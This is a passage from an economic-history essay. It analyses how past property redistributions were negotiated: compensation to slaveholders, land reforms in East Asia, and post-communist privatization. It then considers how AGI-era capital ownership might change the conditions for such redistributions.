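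It is odd that the reformed Parliament paid so much. It did so partly because the Commons could not act alone. The House of Lords, which the reform had not changed, could reject the bill, and colonial assemblies controlled by planters had to write and enforce the detailed rules. Many lenders in the City of London held mortgages on plantations. Most members of the new Commons owned other kinds of property, so they had reason to fear a precedent for taking property without payment.

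The government's first plan, in May 1833, was to lend the planters £15 million and make the freed people serve twelve years of apprenticeship. The planters' representatives turned the loan into a gift of £20 million, while abolitionists got the apprenticeship cut to six years at most. On the 10 percent assumption, twelve years of labour would have been worth 68 percent of the price, while six years of labour plus the £20 million was worth 88 percent. The final terms were therefore better for the owners than the first plan, even though their lobby had just lost an election.

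### The price of consent

A simple condition helps to explain why owners accept some offers and reject others. Suppose an owner's property is worth *V* if he can keep it, but he thinks there is a probability *p* that he will lose it without compensation. If he refuses an offer, he expects to have (1 − *p*)*V* on average. He therefore accepts a payment *C* when

*C* ≥ (1 − *p*)*V*.

Suppose a planter's enslaved workforce is worth £10,000 to him if slavery continues. If he sees a 20 percent chance of losing everything, he would want at least £8,000 to accept abolition. If a revolt and a hostile election raised that chance to 60 percent, he would accept £4,000. A government can get his consent either by paying more or by making him more afraid of what happens if he refuses.

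The Jamaican rebels' revolt raised *p* and so lowered the amount for which owners would settle. This saved British taxpayers money, but the rebels received none of it.

The cash offered was 44 percent of the official value of the enslaved people, so an owner who counted only the cash should have accepted it if he saw at least a 56 percent chance of losing everything. The six years of labour were worth another 44 percent, and once he included them, a 12 percent chance was enough. Few owners in early 1833 can have thought their risk was below 12 percent.

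The official values were lower than *V*, however, because a buyer in the 1820s knew that Parliament might one day abolish slavery and would have paid less. But the commissioners used prices only up to the end of 1830, a year before the revolt, so the owners' payment did not shrink as abolition became more likely.

The condition is a simplification. A frightened or indebted owner may accept less than (1 − *p*)*V* because he cannot risk getting nothing, while an owner who expects a better offer next year will hold out for more. Once the Act had passed, colonial assemblies had little to hold out for, since slavery would end in August 1834 whatever they did. They could only choose whether to take the money, so their cooperation became much cheaper to buy.

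### Landlords under occupation or threat of revolution

The same arithmetic fits the Asian land reforms. In Korea, the landlords' allies first proposed paying 300 percent of a year's crop, roughly the land's full value, which an owner would accept even if he saw no risk of losing the land without compensation. Their second proposal, 240 percent, would have satisfied an owner who saw a 20 percent risk. An owner would accept the final 150 percent only if he saw a risk of at least 50 percent, or about 63 percent after allowing for the slow instalments.

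With North Korea next door, 63 percent may have seemed reasonable. But landlords recovered only an eighth of the land's value, which would have satisfied only someone who saw at least a seven-in-eight chance of getting nothing otherwise, so most of them probably never agreed to it.

An owner without a veto, such as a landlord in occupied Japan, may get much less than (1 − *p*)*V*, so a low payment does not prove that he accepted it. Russia's factory managers, by contrast, had a low *p* and almost a veto.

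### What owners could demand and what they deserved

The condition depends on what an owner could lose and whether he could obstruct the law. The result would be the same for a man who had bought a field honestly and one who had kidnapped its workers. The condition includes the enslaved only as a source of the owner's income.

Some people thought the owners deserved the money. Parliament had protected slavery for generations and the state had taxed the sugar it produced, so they argued that the whole country shared the guilt and could fairly share the cost. Many claimants were widows, annuitants or lenders who had relied on the law. In the preamble to the Act, Parliament called emancipation "just and expedient" but also promised "a reasonable Compensation" to those who would lose their right to enslaved people's labour.

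By this reasoning, the enslaved had a much stronger claim to compensation. If someone who loses the right to another person's work deserves money, so does the person who did the work without pay. The abolitionist Elizabeth Heyrick argued in an 1824 pamphlet that any compensation was due to the slave first. Other opponents of paying slaveholders objected that it treated a crime as a legitimate investment.

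Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the abolitionists in Parliament, accepted paying the slaveholders in order to get the law passed. His choice can be defended in the same way as paying a ransom. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a blog post that admires the British campaign, describes the money as a way to "compensate/bribe" the slaveowners, and "bribe" seems the more accurate word.

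But the need to pay slaveholders to accept abolition did not justify giving nothing to the people they had enslaved. Parliament could have paid the owners and borrowed another £20 million for the 800,000 people being freed, or £25 each, at a cost of another 1.4 percent of state spending a year. It could also have bought them land. The freed had no votes in Parliament and no seats in the colonial assemblies, so they could put pressure on the government only by revolting again.

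### Haiti and Washington

Compensation took other forms elsewhere. The historian Frédérique Beauvois distinguishes payment to slaveholders in money, forced labour and land. Britain combined money and forced labour. In Puerto Rico, owners of more than three slaves received all three.

| Case | What owners received | Who paid | Who held a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1833 | £20 million and up to six years' labour | British taxpayers and the enslaved | The Lords; to some extent, colonial assemblies |
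| Haiti, 1825 | A promise of 150 million francs, later reduced | The freed and their descendants | The French king, through his navy |
| Washington, DC, 1862 | About $300 per enslaved person | American taxpayers | No slaveholder |

Haiti's former slaveholders had already lost their property. The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, then France's richest colony, revolted in 1791, and Haiti declared independence in 1804. In 1825 King Charles X of France sent warships and demanded that Haiti pay the former colonists 150 million francs in return for recognition.

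Since *p* had already reached 1, the colonists would have accepted any payment, so the relevant calculation was Haiti's. If refusing to pay would bring a war or blockade with probability *q*, at a cost of *L*, a country should pay up to *qL*. Facing a 50 percent chance of a war costing 400 million francs, for example, it would pay up to 200 million. The demand reflected the strength of the French navy and was unrelated to anything Haitians owed.

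Haiti could not raise the first instalment of 30 million francs from its own revenue, so it borrowed the money in Paris, where the bankers kept 6 million of it. In 1838 France reduced the total indemnity to 90 million. People who had freed themselves, and later their grandchildren, paid their former owners for decades, largely through taxes on coffee.

In Washington, by contrast, the owners had almost no power. Congress governed the city directly, and most Southern members had left to join the rebellion. In April 1862 Congress freed everyone enslaved there at once, without apprenticeship. It provided $1 million for the owners, an average of about $300 for each person freed, and another $100,000 to help freed people leave the country.

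Goldin calculates that $300 was slightly less than half of what a slave had cost in the area in 1860. Owners readily accepted it, and Goldin thinks they probably feared expropriation. By the condition above, they should have accepted if they thought the chance of getting nothing was a little over 50 percent, which was a reasonable guess during a civil war.

Goldin also calculates that buying the freedom of everyone enslaved in the United States in 1860 would have cost $2.7 billion, which the country could have paid off over thirty years with a tax of about 5 percent of average income. The Civil War cost far more, even before counting the dead. But Goldin notes that if everyone had known that in advance, the South could have held out for much more. An owner's minimum price is (1 − *p*)*V*, but a group of owners with a veto can demand anything up to what the conflict would cost the other side.

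Such a group can also lose by refusing a deal. In 1862 President Lincoln asked the slave states that had stayed in the Union to accept abolition with federal compensation, and Congress considered a bill offering them the same $300 per enslaved person. The states could refuse, and all of them did. By the end of 1865 slavery was illegal in all of these states, and the owners got nothing for the people they still held.

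## How first allocations shaped later political power

The American slaveholders who refused compensation lost the people they had owned but kept their land. Within five years of the Civil War, the Constitution barred states from denying men the vote because of their race, and freed people outnumbered planters many times over. Yet the South kept its large plantations and poorly paid, uneducated workforce, and stayed relatively poor until the middle of the twentieth century, as Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) note in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*.

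### Votes against money

They explain this by distinguishing de jure political power, which institutions grant through votes and offices, from de facto power, which comes from wealth, weapons or the ability to organise. A new constitution can give people votes without taking away anyone's wealth or weapons.

Small groups find it easier to build de facto power because each member has more at stake. Suppose 1,000 planters employ a million workers, who each produce $100 worth of crops a year. In a competitive labour market, each worker would earn the full $100. If the planters control the law, they can hold wages down to $54. They keep $36 per worker, and the other $10 is lost because forced labour is inefficient. Each worker loses $46 a year, while each planter gains $36,000. The workers lose more in total, but a planter has nearly 800 times as much at stake as a worker, so he will readily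 pay for a newspaper, a sheriff or an armed gang. A worker has little reason to fund a campaign for fair wages, because if it succeeds he gets his $46 whether or not he contributed.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite and the citizens compete for control in every period. In a simple version where only the elite spends money on politics, the elite wins if

φ*S* ≥ ω + η.

Here *S* is what the elite spends, φ is how much power each dollar buys, ω is how well the citizens happen to organise in that period, and η is the extra power that democracy gives them. The winners set the current economic rules and choose the political system for the next period. Owners can therefore use their wealth to get rules that protect it, then use that wealth to win again.

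Suppose a country becomes democratic, which gives citizens 100 extra units of power, and each $1,000 of elite spending buys 2 units. The elite can restore its old chance of winning by spending another $50,000. It will want to do so if winning is worth as much as before and influence costs the same. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance. The political system changes, but the economic rules are as likely to favour the elite as before. Democracy can even be more wasteful than the old system, because the elite spends more on getting its way.

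The invariance result depends on money buying as much influence in a democracy as in a dictatorship. If democratic institutions are strong enough, democracy can instead become permanent in the model. Besides outspending the new voters, Southern planters and their allies used violence and new laws to take the vote away from most Black men. The South is therefore a better example of wealth and rules shaping each other than of exact invariance.

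A property reset changes what the elite has to gain from keeping wages down. If 100,000 families owned the plantations instead of 1,000, cheap labour would be worth $360 a year to each family, and few would pay for a gang to hold wages low. But new owners also have votes and their own interests to protect.

### How new landowners voted in Japan

Japan's land reform offers the best evidence on how new owners use their votes. Chiang and colleagues collected records from 6,408 villages, towns and cities. On average, 49 percent of households in a locality had received land, but the share varied widely. They compared each locality's share with its results in the 1955 general election, adjusting for population, prefecture and its vote in April 1947, shortly before the land changed hands.

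Where the share of households receiving land was 24.5 percentage points higher (one standard deviation, a measure of how much places typically differ), the two main conservative parties won 1.47 points more of the vote and the Socialists 1.52 points less. The Communists' share, only 1 percent of the vote, was hardly any lower. A place's vote in 1947 barely predicted how much land would change hands there, and adjusting for it reduced the conservative gain only slightly, from 1.67 points to 1.47. Local politics before the reform therefore probably doesn't explain the result.

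Other differences between villages might explain the gain, so Chiang and colleagues also used the share of flat land as an instrument. Flat land had favoured large estates worked by tenants, which gave the reform more to redistribute. With this instrument, the conservatives' gain per standard deviation rises to 6.0 points, or 8.6 points after adjusting for rainfall and distance to rivers and the coast. These estimates are four to six times as large as those made without the instrument, though the researchers call them "somewhat larger".

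How much the reform mattered depends heavily on which estimate is right. By the ordinary estimate, giving land to 49 percent of households added about 3 points to the conservative vote in an average locality; by the instrumental estimates, it added 12 or 17 points. The conservatives' average share rose by 13 points between 1947 and 1955, from 55.7 to 68.8 percent, and some of that may have come from a centrist party that dissolved in 1950. If the highest estimate is right, the reform's effect was larger than the whole rise. This is possible if something else was reducing the conservative vote, but it is not very likely.

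Flat places may have differed in other ways that helped conservatives, such as richer rice farms or better links to markets. Adding three geographical controls raised the estimate by more than 40 percent, which casts doubt on the instrument because it is supposed to be unrelated to such differences. The ordinary estimate could also be too low, because the researchers had to match old records to new municipal boundaries. Errors of that kind usually make an effect look smaller, but they would have to be enormous to shrink it by three-quarters.

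The instrumental estimates are also imprecise. The 95 percent range for the lower one runs from about 0.5 to 11.5 points per standard deviation, which includes the ordinary estimate. The evidence that land reform helped conservatives is fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Even with 17 points subtracted from their vote share, conservatives would have kept a narrow majority in the average locality, so the reform probably did not create their dominance in 1955.

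Chiang and colleagues also looked at a 1955 survey of men's party preferences. Sons of tenant farmers were 6 percentage points more likely to choose a conservative party than other men aged 20 to 45. The difference grew to about 10 points when the researchers excluded sons of owner-farmers from the comparison group because some of their families had also received land. They see this as stronger evidence that parents passed on the reform's political effects.

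The survey evidence may be weaker. Without the owner-farmers' sons, it mostly compares men from farming families with men from other families, and the two groups may have voted differently before anyone received land. The survey also didn't record whether a man's father had received land, and it took place only six to eight years after the reform, too early to show that the effect lasted for generations.

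### Gratitude, ideology or a wish for stability?

Chiang and colleagues studied four elections held in Taiwan between 1972 and 1980, 19 to 27 years after land was redistributed in 1953. Where the share of households that received land was 1 percentage point higher, the ruling Kuomintang won about 0.5 points more of the vote. Where the share that lost land was 1 point higher, it won about 0.7 points less, though this estimate is only marginally significant. Instrumental-variable estimates were similar.

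These two effects roughly cancel out. In the average township, 18 percent of households received land and 9.6 percent lost some, so the reform would have gained the Kuomintang 9.2 points from households that received land and cost it 6.8 from those that lost it. The net gain of 2.4 points is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Taiwan had held no comparable election before 1953, so the researchers could not check whether the townships that received more land already favored the party. Martial law banned new parties until 1987, and the government watched and often manipulated elections, which makes it harder to tell what voters wanted.

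Gratitude, the simplest reason for new owners to support a ruling party, does not fit the Japanese case. The Socialists lost votes where more households received land, although they had backed the reform and a Socialist prime minister, Tetsu Katayama, was in office when land transfers began. Ladejinsky, the American adviser, considered the Socialist politician Hiroo Wada the reform's true architect.

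Receiving land does not seem to have made people in Taiwan more favourable to markets. In surveys from 1984 to 1992, people in townships with more land recipients were no more likely to agree that everyone benefits when the rich earn more, or that company profits are the best way to raise living standards. In Mexico, by contrast, a study that Chiang and colleagues cite found that farmers with full title moved towards the pro-market party.

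Respondents to the same Taiwanese surveys also said whether they thought opposition parties make politics chaotic and whether groups with different opinions threaten local stability. People in townships with more recipients agreed more often with both statements. For the statement about opposition parties, the link was stronger among people aged 50 or over, who were more likely to remember the reform. Chiang and colleagues conclude that new owners wanted stability because they had something to lose, so they supported whoever was in power.

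This explanation is sensible, but the evidence for it is split between two countries. The evidence against gratitude comes from Japan, while the survey evidence that voters wanted stability comes only from Taiwan. The Kuomintang carried out Taiwan's reform alone, so gratitude would explain the votes there just as well. People who like a ruling party for any reason also tend to say that opposition parties cause chaos, so the survey answers don't rule out gratitude. A better test would have been a survey of Japanese farmers who had received land from a coalition and then stopped voting for one of its members.

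### Weaker landlords and stronger ruling parties

Land reform in Japan and Taiwan took away landlords' main source of de facto power. A landlord who could evict a family had some influence over how it voted, and could use rents to pay for campaigns. Landowners in the Philippines kept both advantages and used them to weaken reform. On this reading, Japan and Taiwan redistributed land before landlords could use their wealth to capture the new governments and shape rules to protect that wealth.

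The less flattering reading is that Taiwan's land reform helped the ruling Kuomintang. The party had killed an estimated 10,000 people while putting down the 1947 uprising, and it needed support in the countryside. In 1951 its leader, Chiang Kai-shek, told senior members to study the Communists' methods and give them "a taste of their own medicine". The reform gave farmers land and took it from landlords, who were among the few people with enough money and standing to organise an opposition.

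Both readings can be true, because a reset that disperses wealth can leave the state with fewer rivals. The political outcome depended on formal power. Similar property reforms supported a democratic government in Japan and a dictatorship in Taiwan. Japan's conservative parties merged later in 1955 and governed for 38 years, but they had to win free elections, and farmers who depended on them could also vote against them. Taiwan's farmers had no legal opposition party to support.

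### Early winners who blocked further reform

Like the farmers, the people who gained most from the end of communism wanted to protect what they had. Some of them had profited from incomplete market reforms, so protecting their gains meant preventing further reform.

Hellman (1998) argues in *Winners Take All* that voters hurt by economic reform did not stop it. Most economists had expected reform to make people poorer before it made them richer, following a J-shaped path, and feared that voters would remove reformers at the low point. Poland had seven prime ministers between 1990 and 1997 but kept reforming. Voters replaced reform governments in six countries, but the World Bank's scores for economic liberalisation fell in only two of them, and only slightly.

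Hellman found that managers, bankers and local officials who had already profited from reform were more serious obstacles to further reform. Suppose oil costs $3 a barrel at home, where the state controls the price, and $15 abroad. A manager cannot profit from the difference while the state also controls exports, but once he can export freely, he makes $12 a barrel. If the government then frees the domestic price too, oil costs $15 everywhere and his profit disappears. He will therefore support free trade but oppose free prices. Hellman calls the result a partial reform equilibrium. The economy stays half-reformed because the people who gain from this can stop the next step.

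In Hellman's model, partial reform should produce the most inequality and the deepest recessions. His figures, which leave out countries at war, fit this prediction.

| Extent of reform | Average rise in Gini coefficient, 1987–88 to 1993–94 | Average fall in output, 1989 to 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 18 percent | 19 percent |
| High intermediate | 43 percent | 35 percent |
| Low intermediate | 53 percent | 43 percent |
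| Slow | 30 percent | 28 percent |

The obvious remedy would be to give more power to the people who lost from earlier reforms, since they have strong reason to demand the next one. Countries with stronger political rights did reform further, with a correlation of 0.78, and so did countries whose governments had more coalition partners. This supports the criticism that Russia's leaders weakened their own position by postponing elections in the early 1990s.

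But the correlation doesn't show that democracy caused reform, as Hellman acknowledges for this kind of evidence. The advanced reformers were mostly close to western Europe and hoped to join the European Union, which wanted both democracy and markets. A deep recession may also have stopped a government from reforming further, rather than stalled reform causing the recession.

The Czech Republic shows another weakness in the measures. A country can score well on a reform index without adopting the reform its new financiers least want. The Czech government freed prices and privatized quickly but left investment funds with little supervision. The country counts as an advanced reformer, yet the income share of its richest fifth grew more than in many half-reformed countries.

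### Why new owners may not demand the rule of law

Russia's reformers had expected new owners to want good laws. They argued that any managers who stole from state firms would stop once they owned the firms, and would lobby for courts to protect their property. Hoff and Stiglitz (2004) test the logic of this claim in *After the Big Bang*. Stiglitz was already a prominent critic of Russia's rapid privatization, but their model helps the reformers' case by assuming that no owner is powerful enough to buy private favours from the state.

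The argument has four steps.

1. Each owner chooses either to build up a firm or to strip its assets. Building takes time and contracts, so it pays much better under the rule of law.
2. This choice shapes the owner's politics. Builders want the rule of law, while strippers don't need it and may fear it.
3. The more strippers there are, the less likely the rule of law becomes.
4. As it becomes less likely, building looks less profitable, so more owners strip.

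Hoff and Stiglitz give a numerical example. Building pays 1 under the rule of law and ¼ without it. Stripping pays somewhere between 0 and 1, depending on the owner's talent for it, with owners spread evenly across that range. If a fraction *x* of owners strip, the chance of getting the rule of law is (1 − *x*)². The expected return to building is therefore

¼ + ¾(1 − *x*)².

If nobody strips, building pays 1, and nobody can do better by stripping. But suppose 10 percent of owners strip anyway. The expected return to building falls to 0.86, so the 14 percent of owners who can make more by stripping do so. That lowers the return to 0.80, and 20 percent strip. This continues until two-thirds of owners are stripping. Building then pays ⅓ on average, the same as the least talented stripper makes, so nobody else switches.

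At that point, the chance of getting the rule of law is only one in nine, although every owner would do at least as well by building value under the rule of law as by stripping assets without it. Average income is 5/9 of what it could have been. Stripping is still a reasonable choice for each owner, because one owner who starts building and campaigning for better courts hardly changes the odds.

An owner who has stripped his firm's assets may not vote for good courts later, even though he already has the money. In *The Transition Process in Postcommunist Societies* (2004), Hoff and Stiglitz argue that he has less left for courts to protect. He may also fear that honest courts would investigate how he got rich, and he could already enjoy the rule of law elsewhere by moving his money abroad. Capital flight from Russia averaged about $15–20 billion a year between 1995 and 2001, or 5 percent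 of GDP.

A 1999 survey of firms gives this account some support. In Russia, 73 percent of firms did not trust the legal system to uphold their contracts and property rights, compared with 55 percent in the Czech Republic and 25 percent in Poland. Distrust was lower where shareholders were better protected. But firms in countries that exported a lot of oil and minerals also tended to distrust the courts, perhaps because such goods are easy to strip. The sample with data on these exports has only 14 countries, so it cannot separate the effect of privatization from that of oil or a longer communist past.

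The model is also too flexible. With different numbers, it has a stable good outcome as well as a bad one, and Hoff and Stiglitz suggest that a country's history determines which one it gets. They list so many disadvantages for Russia, including hyperinflation, corruption and expensive credit, that the model could hardly fail to explain the result. The model is more useful for refuting the reformers' assumption that private owners would demand good laws. In the model, owners may not demand them even when good laws would make all of them richer.

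### The Russian state and the oligarchs

Russia's oligarchs had more power than the small owners in this model. After the loans-for-shares privatizations, they owned major companies and television channels, and they had helped re-elect President Yeltsin. They later lost that political power, which suggests that property alone does not secure it.

Russia's oligarchs lost much of their political power after Vladimir Putin became president in 2000. Prosecutors jailed the television owner Vladimir Gusinsky that June, and he agreed to hand over his media company in return for his freedom. The European Court of Human Rights later found that the state had used his detention to force the deal. Boris Berezovsky, who had supported Putin's rise, fled the same year and gave up his stake in another channel. In 2003 police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the main owner of Yukos, who had been funding opposition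 parties. The state sent Yukos enormous tax bills and in December 2004 auctioned its largest oil-producing unit. An unknown company won the auction, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that company within days.

By then Khodorkovsky had more to gain from honest courts than in the 1990s, because he was building Yukos up instead of stripping its assets. But he and other tycoons had spent years bending the law, and few institutions were left that could protect him from a president who did the same. Most Russians also thought the tycoons had stolen their companies, so a campaign against them was popular and their property was easier to take away.

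Other oligarchs kept their fortunes by staying out of Putin's way. Potanin held on to his stake in Norilsk Nickel, and in 2005 Abramovich and his partners sold Sibneft to the state-controlled gas company Gazprom for about $13 billion. They were still rich, but they now needed Putin's tolerance to stay that way. This is consistent with Hellman's account of the 1990s, when early winners could block reforms, but it shows that they could not overrule a state that controlled the police and prosecutors and was willing to use them.

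### How planter families recovered

American slaveholders lost a large part of their property at once, but their families regained their position. Bunk, an American history website, reports in *White Americans' Hold on Wealth Is Old, Deep, and Nearly Unshakeable* that wealth among the largest slaveholding families fell by 38 percent at the median between 1860 and 1870, and by 75 percent among the richest.

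*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) follows and compares white Southern households that were equally wealthy in 1860 but held different amounts of that wealth in enslaved people. Suppose two families each had $50,000. One held $30,000 of it in enslaved people and the other held $10,000, with the rest in land. If land kept its value, emancipation would leave the first family with $20,000 and the second with $40,000. If the families' wealth depended only on what they inherited, the first should have stayed behind for a long time.

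Families that had owned more slaves were poorer in 1870 than families that had been equally wealthy before the Civil War but had owned fewer. But their sons had almost caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940.

The estimated date of the slaveholding families' recovery depends on the version of the study. An early version of *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* found that the sons had recovered by 1880, and a later working paper by Ager and colleagues found that the grandsons had overtaken their counterparts in education and occupation by 1940. The published version's claims are weaker on both points. All three versions compare slaveholding families with other white families that had been just as rich, so they don't show that each planter's son regained what his father had lost, since both groups could have become poorer.

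Ager and colleagues think that connections to other elite families may have helped the sons of former slaveholders. These sons married into other former slaveholding families, and the early version of the paper suggests that these networks got them white-collar jobs and credit. Skills and business talent seem to have mattered less. Emancipation ended the planters' ownership of people but left these relationships intact, so a ruined planter's son with no money of his own might still have a father-in-law who knew a banker or needed a manager for his store.

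The planters also kept their land. Naked Capitalism's *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (2019), a column on the same research, notes that no large redistribution of land followed the war. The families' recovery therefore can't show that their networks would have been enough to restore their position if they had lost everything. Taiwan is a partial comparison, because its prewar elite came to dominate the boards of the companies whose shares had gone to landlords.

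The study measures wealth and occupation, not political office, but the planters' connections probably helped them in politics too. There were fewer planters to organise than freed workers, and the planters already knew and trusted one another. Most freed families had no land and no relatives who could lend them money.

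## Which conditions of past resets AGI would change

After the American Civil War, the planters kept their land because no government with the power to take it was willing to. The resets that passed and lasted mostly met these conditions:

1. The enforcer did not depend on the owners. The American occupiers owed Japan's landlords nothing, and neither did the Kuomintang in Taiwan.
2. The owners had lost a war or their good name, like the Korean landlords who had cooperated with the Japanese.
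3. Officials could register the assets, and owners could not take them abroad.
4. The recipients could work the asset. Most were already farming it.
5. Elites feared something worse than a settlement, such as a revolution.

Japan met all five conditions. In Russia, managers were strong enough to bargain over the rules, and most citizens could not run or supervise a factory, so insiders took control. The list is based on a handful of cases, so it is only a rough guide.

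### Which assets would earn the income

Growiec and colleagues model an economy that needs physical capital, including chips and robots, and cognitive work to direct it. People and AI can both do the cognitive work. Machines and cognitive work complement each other, since a robot without instructions produces nothing.

Their general formula leaves several numbers open. With a simple choice of those numbers, output is

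2*KS* / (*K* + *S*),

where *K* is the amount of machinery and *S* the amount of cognitive work. If each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output, machine owners receive a share *S* / (*K* + *S*) of all income. Their share therefore rises as machines become scarcer relative to cognitive work.

| | Before AI | AI arrives | Machines catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 100 | 100 | 900 |
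| Cognitive work by people | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cognitive work by AI | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Output | 100 | 180 | 900 |
| Income of machine owners | 50 | 162 | 450 |
| Income of workers | 50 | 2 | 50 |
| Income of AI software owners | 0 | 16 | 400 |

When AI arrives in this example, output rises by 80 percent but wages fall from 50 to 2. Machine owners get 90 percent of all income, and their share approaches 100 percent as cognitive work becomes more abundant. A person's income then depends almost entirely on how much capital they own, so income inequality moves towards the level of capital inequality. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth.

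The owners of AI software may do very well at first, but their share of income tends to zero in the long run. Software can spread quickly to all the available hardware, so hardware becomes the scarce input. If this is right, a reset that divided up AI models and left chips and robots alone would miss most of the income.

The last column of the table shows how much the division of income depends on machines staying scarce. If machines catch up with cognitive work, their owners get only half of all income, and workers earn as much as before. Growiec and colleagues assume as a baseline that machines and cognitive work grow at the same rate in the long run. Taken literally, that would hold the machine owners' share constant. Their result that the share approaches one requires cognitive work to keep outgrowing machines, which could happen if programmers, or AIs, keep getting more work out of each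 chip.

The model also assumes that AI can do every essential task, that it obeys its owners, and that each input earns roughly what it contributes. Without new policies, capital stays as unequally distributed as it is now. The model leaves out land and energy, although its own logic implies that income could shift to them from machines if robots could build robots cheaply. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more cautious in *How to Count AIs*, saying that where the gains go is a hard question that depends on several markets at once.

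### Owners who have not been defeated

Past enforcers could anger the owners without serious consequences. A government dealing with AI companies would probably be at peace and might depend on them for tax revenue, weapons and the software that runs its offices. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect companies that replace workers with AI to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. In that case, the companies might weaken a reset law as it was being written, as landlords did in the Philippines.

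The owners of AI companies have not lost a war, and many customers like their products. A serious accident or a corruption scandal could discredit them, but a government cannot count on either. Many savers own shares in these companies through pension funds, so a seizure would hurt them as well as the founders.

Foreign ownership makes this harder for most countries. Suppose foreigners own 80 percent of the machines in the example above, and all of the AI software. Before AI, 40 of the country's 100 units of output go abroad and residents keep 60. After AI, about 146 of 180 go abroad and residents keep 34. Growiec and colleagues point out that foreign ownership can make incomes within the country more equal, because some of the richest recipients live elsewhere, but only by making the country poorer. For residents, the arithmetic would be the same if AI systems owned themselves and kept the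 income.

In Korea and Taiwan, foreign-owned land was the easiest to redistribute, because its Japanese owners had lost the war and gone home. A country that seized a foreign company's data centres would be taking them from owners whose government was undefeated and possibly much stronger. It would also get only the buildings and hardware, and might lose access to the company's newest models. Poorer countries may have few other ways to keep up with rich ones. In the Forethought podcast episode *Will Automation Cause Runaway Inequality*, the economist Phil Trammell discusses why they might stop catching up after full automation.

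### Land stays put, but hardware wears out

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, differ from farmland in almost every way that matters to a reset. Chips and robots are between the two.

| | Farmland | Factories | Chips, data centres and robots | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful life | Indefinite | Decades | Years | Until a better model appears |
| Can it leave the country? | No | Rarely | Chips and robots can | Yes, as a file |
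| Can households each own a piece? | Yes | Only as shares | Some robots; otherwise as shares | Yes, as copies, but they need hardware to run them |
| Can owners make more of it? | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Governments can find large data centres. Growiec and colleagues note that meters already measure electricity use, and that selling permits before anyone builds chips or robots would make evasion harder than taxing the hardware afterwards. A ban on exporting chips could also keep existing hardware in the country for a while.

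AI hardware loses value as it ages, so owners can shift their capital abroad without moving any equipment, by building the replacements there. If equipment loses a third of its value every year and all the replacements are built abroad, only 13 percent of the original value is left in the country after five years. West Germany's levy worked partly because it taxed what people had owned on a past date. A similar levy on AI companies would still bind the owners, but the capital it was based on might soon be a small part of the total.

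New capital can also shrink the share that a reset gives citizens. Suppose citizens receive half of all AI capital, which earns 10 percent a year. They spend their income, while the other owners reinvest theirs. After 25 years the citizens' share has fallen from 50 to about 8 percent, even if nobody has sold anything. Growiec and colleagues say that income from universal basic capital would naturally keep pace with the total capital stock. That is true only if citizens' profits are also reinvested, or if the scheme keeps giving them shares in new capital. Japanese landlords could not rebuild their position through such reinvestment, because they could create almost no new farmland.

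Taxes on things that stay put avoid some of these problems. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend taxing the income from fixed assets such as unimproved land, radio spectrum and unique datasets, because the tax does not discourage anyone from producing more. Land under a data centre is a good example. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today, so such taxes may raise little at first.

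Trammell and Ho observe that a company's shareholders can receive dividends wherever it moves, whereas a basic income depends on the state's power to tax firms doing business within its borders. But shareholders are still vulnerable to whoever controls the company, as investors in the Czech funds discovered.

### No tenant on the plot

Nobody has the same relationship to a data centre that a tenant has to the field he farms. Its employees come closest, but there are few of them and they are already insiders. The people whose writing was used to train the models have some claim, and so do the taxpayers who funded earlier research.

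Arbel, Goldstein and Salib mention another option, focusing on people who lose their jobs to automation. That would resemble West Germany's payments to people who had lost homes and businesses. But it would leave out children and anyone else who had no job to lose. An equal share for every citizen is simpler, though it gives each person a stake too small to justify watching the managers.

AGI might make it easier for owners to earn an income from their property. Romanian villagers who got their land back often had no tractor and were too old to farm, whereas a robot that could do any job would not need a skilled owner. People could rent out a robot or some computing power and live on the proceeds.

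Whether small owners could compete with large companies depends on economies of scale. Growiec and colleagues expect a few companies to dominate, because frontier models are very expensive to train and software can spread quickly across hardware. Splitting such a company among households would be far more wasteful than splitting an estate among farmers. But if many cheap models could do most of the valuable work, small owners might survive. A government planning a reset would have to either guess which outcome will happen or give people shares in a broad fund.

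### Would elites still need a settlement?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have looked after their citizens largely because they needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police, who may refuse to shoot at people like themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that obedient AI could end this dependence on people by performing the key functions of the state.

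*The Technology of Liberalism*, an online essay, also argues that ordinary people have done better when important technologies made elites depend on them. The economist Daron Acemoglu told the podcast host Yascha Mounk that companies shared their gains after the Second World War because they needed more workers to expand. He knows of no society that sustained shared prosperity without growth in wages and employment.

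Fear of revolt helped to explain Britain's payment to slaveholders, and elites who no longer feared revolt might demand more for their property. If an owner's property is worth 100 and he sees a 50 percent risk of losing it all, he will settle for 50. If AI police reduce that risk to 5 percent, he will hold out for 95. This is an argument for settling early. *Position* (2026), a paper that favours taxing the use of AI models, likewise urges governments to pass such taxes before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

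The eight resets support this view only in part, because threats other than strikes forced most of the owners to settle. Korean landlords faced a threat from North Korea, British ministers feared another revolt in the Caribbean, and West German parties feared losing the votes of expellees. Labour mattered less directly, since putting down a revolt takes human soldiers. AGI would therefore weaken these threats most if it replaced police and armies as well as ordinary workers.

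Trammell and Ho reply that this view may be too fatalistic, given how much rich countries already pay to people who cannot work. They suggest that such support can last without the recipients working, because each rich person pays taxes to avoid punishment by a legal system that other rich people's taxes fund.

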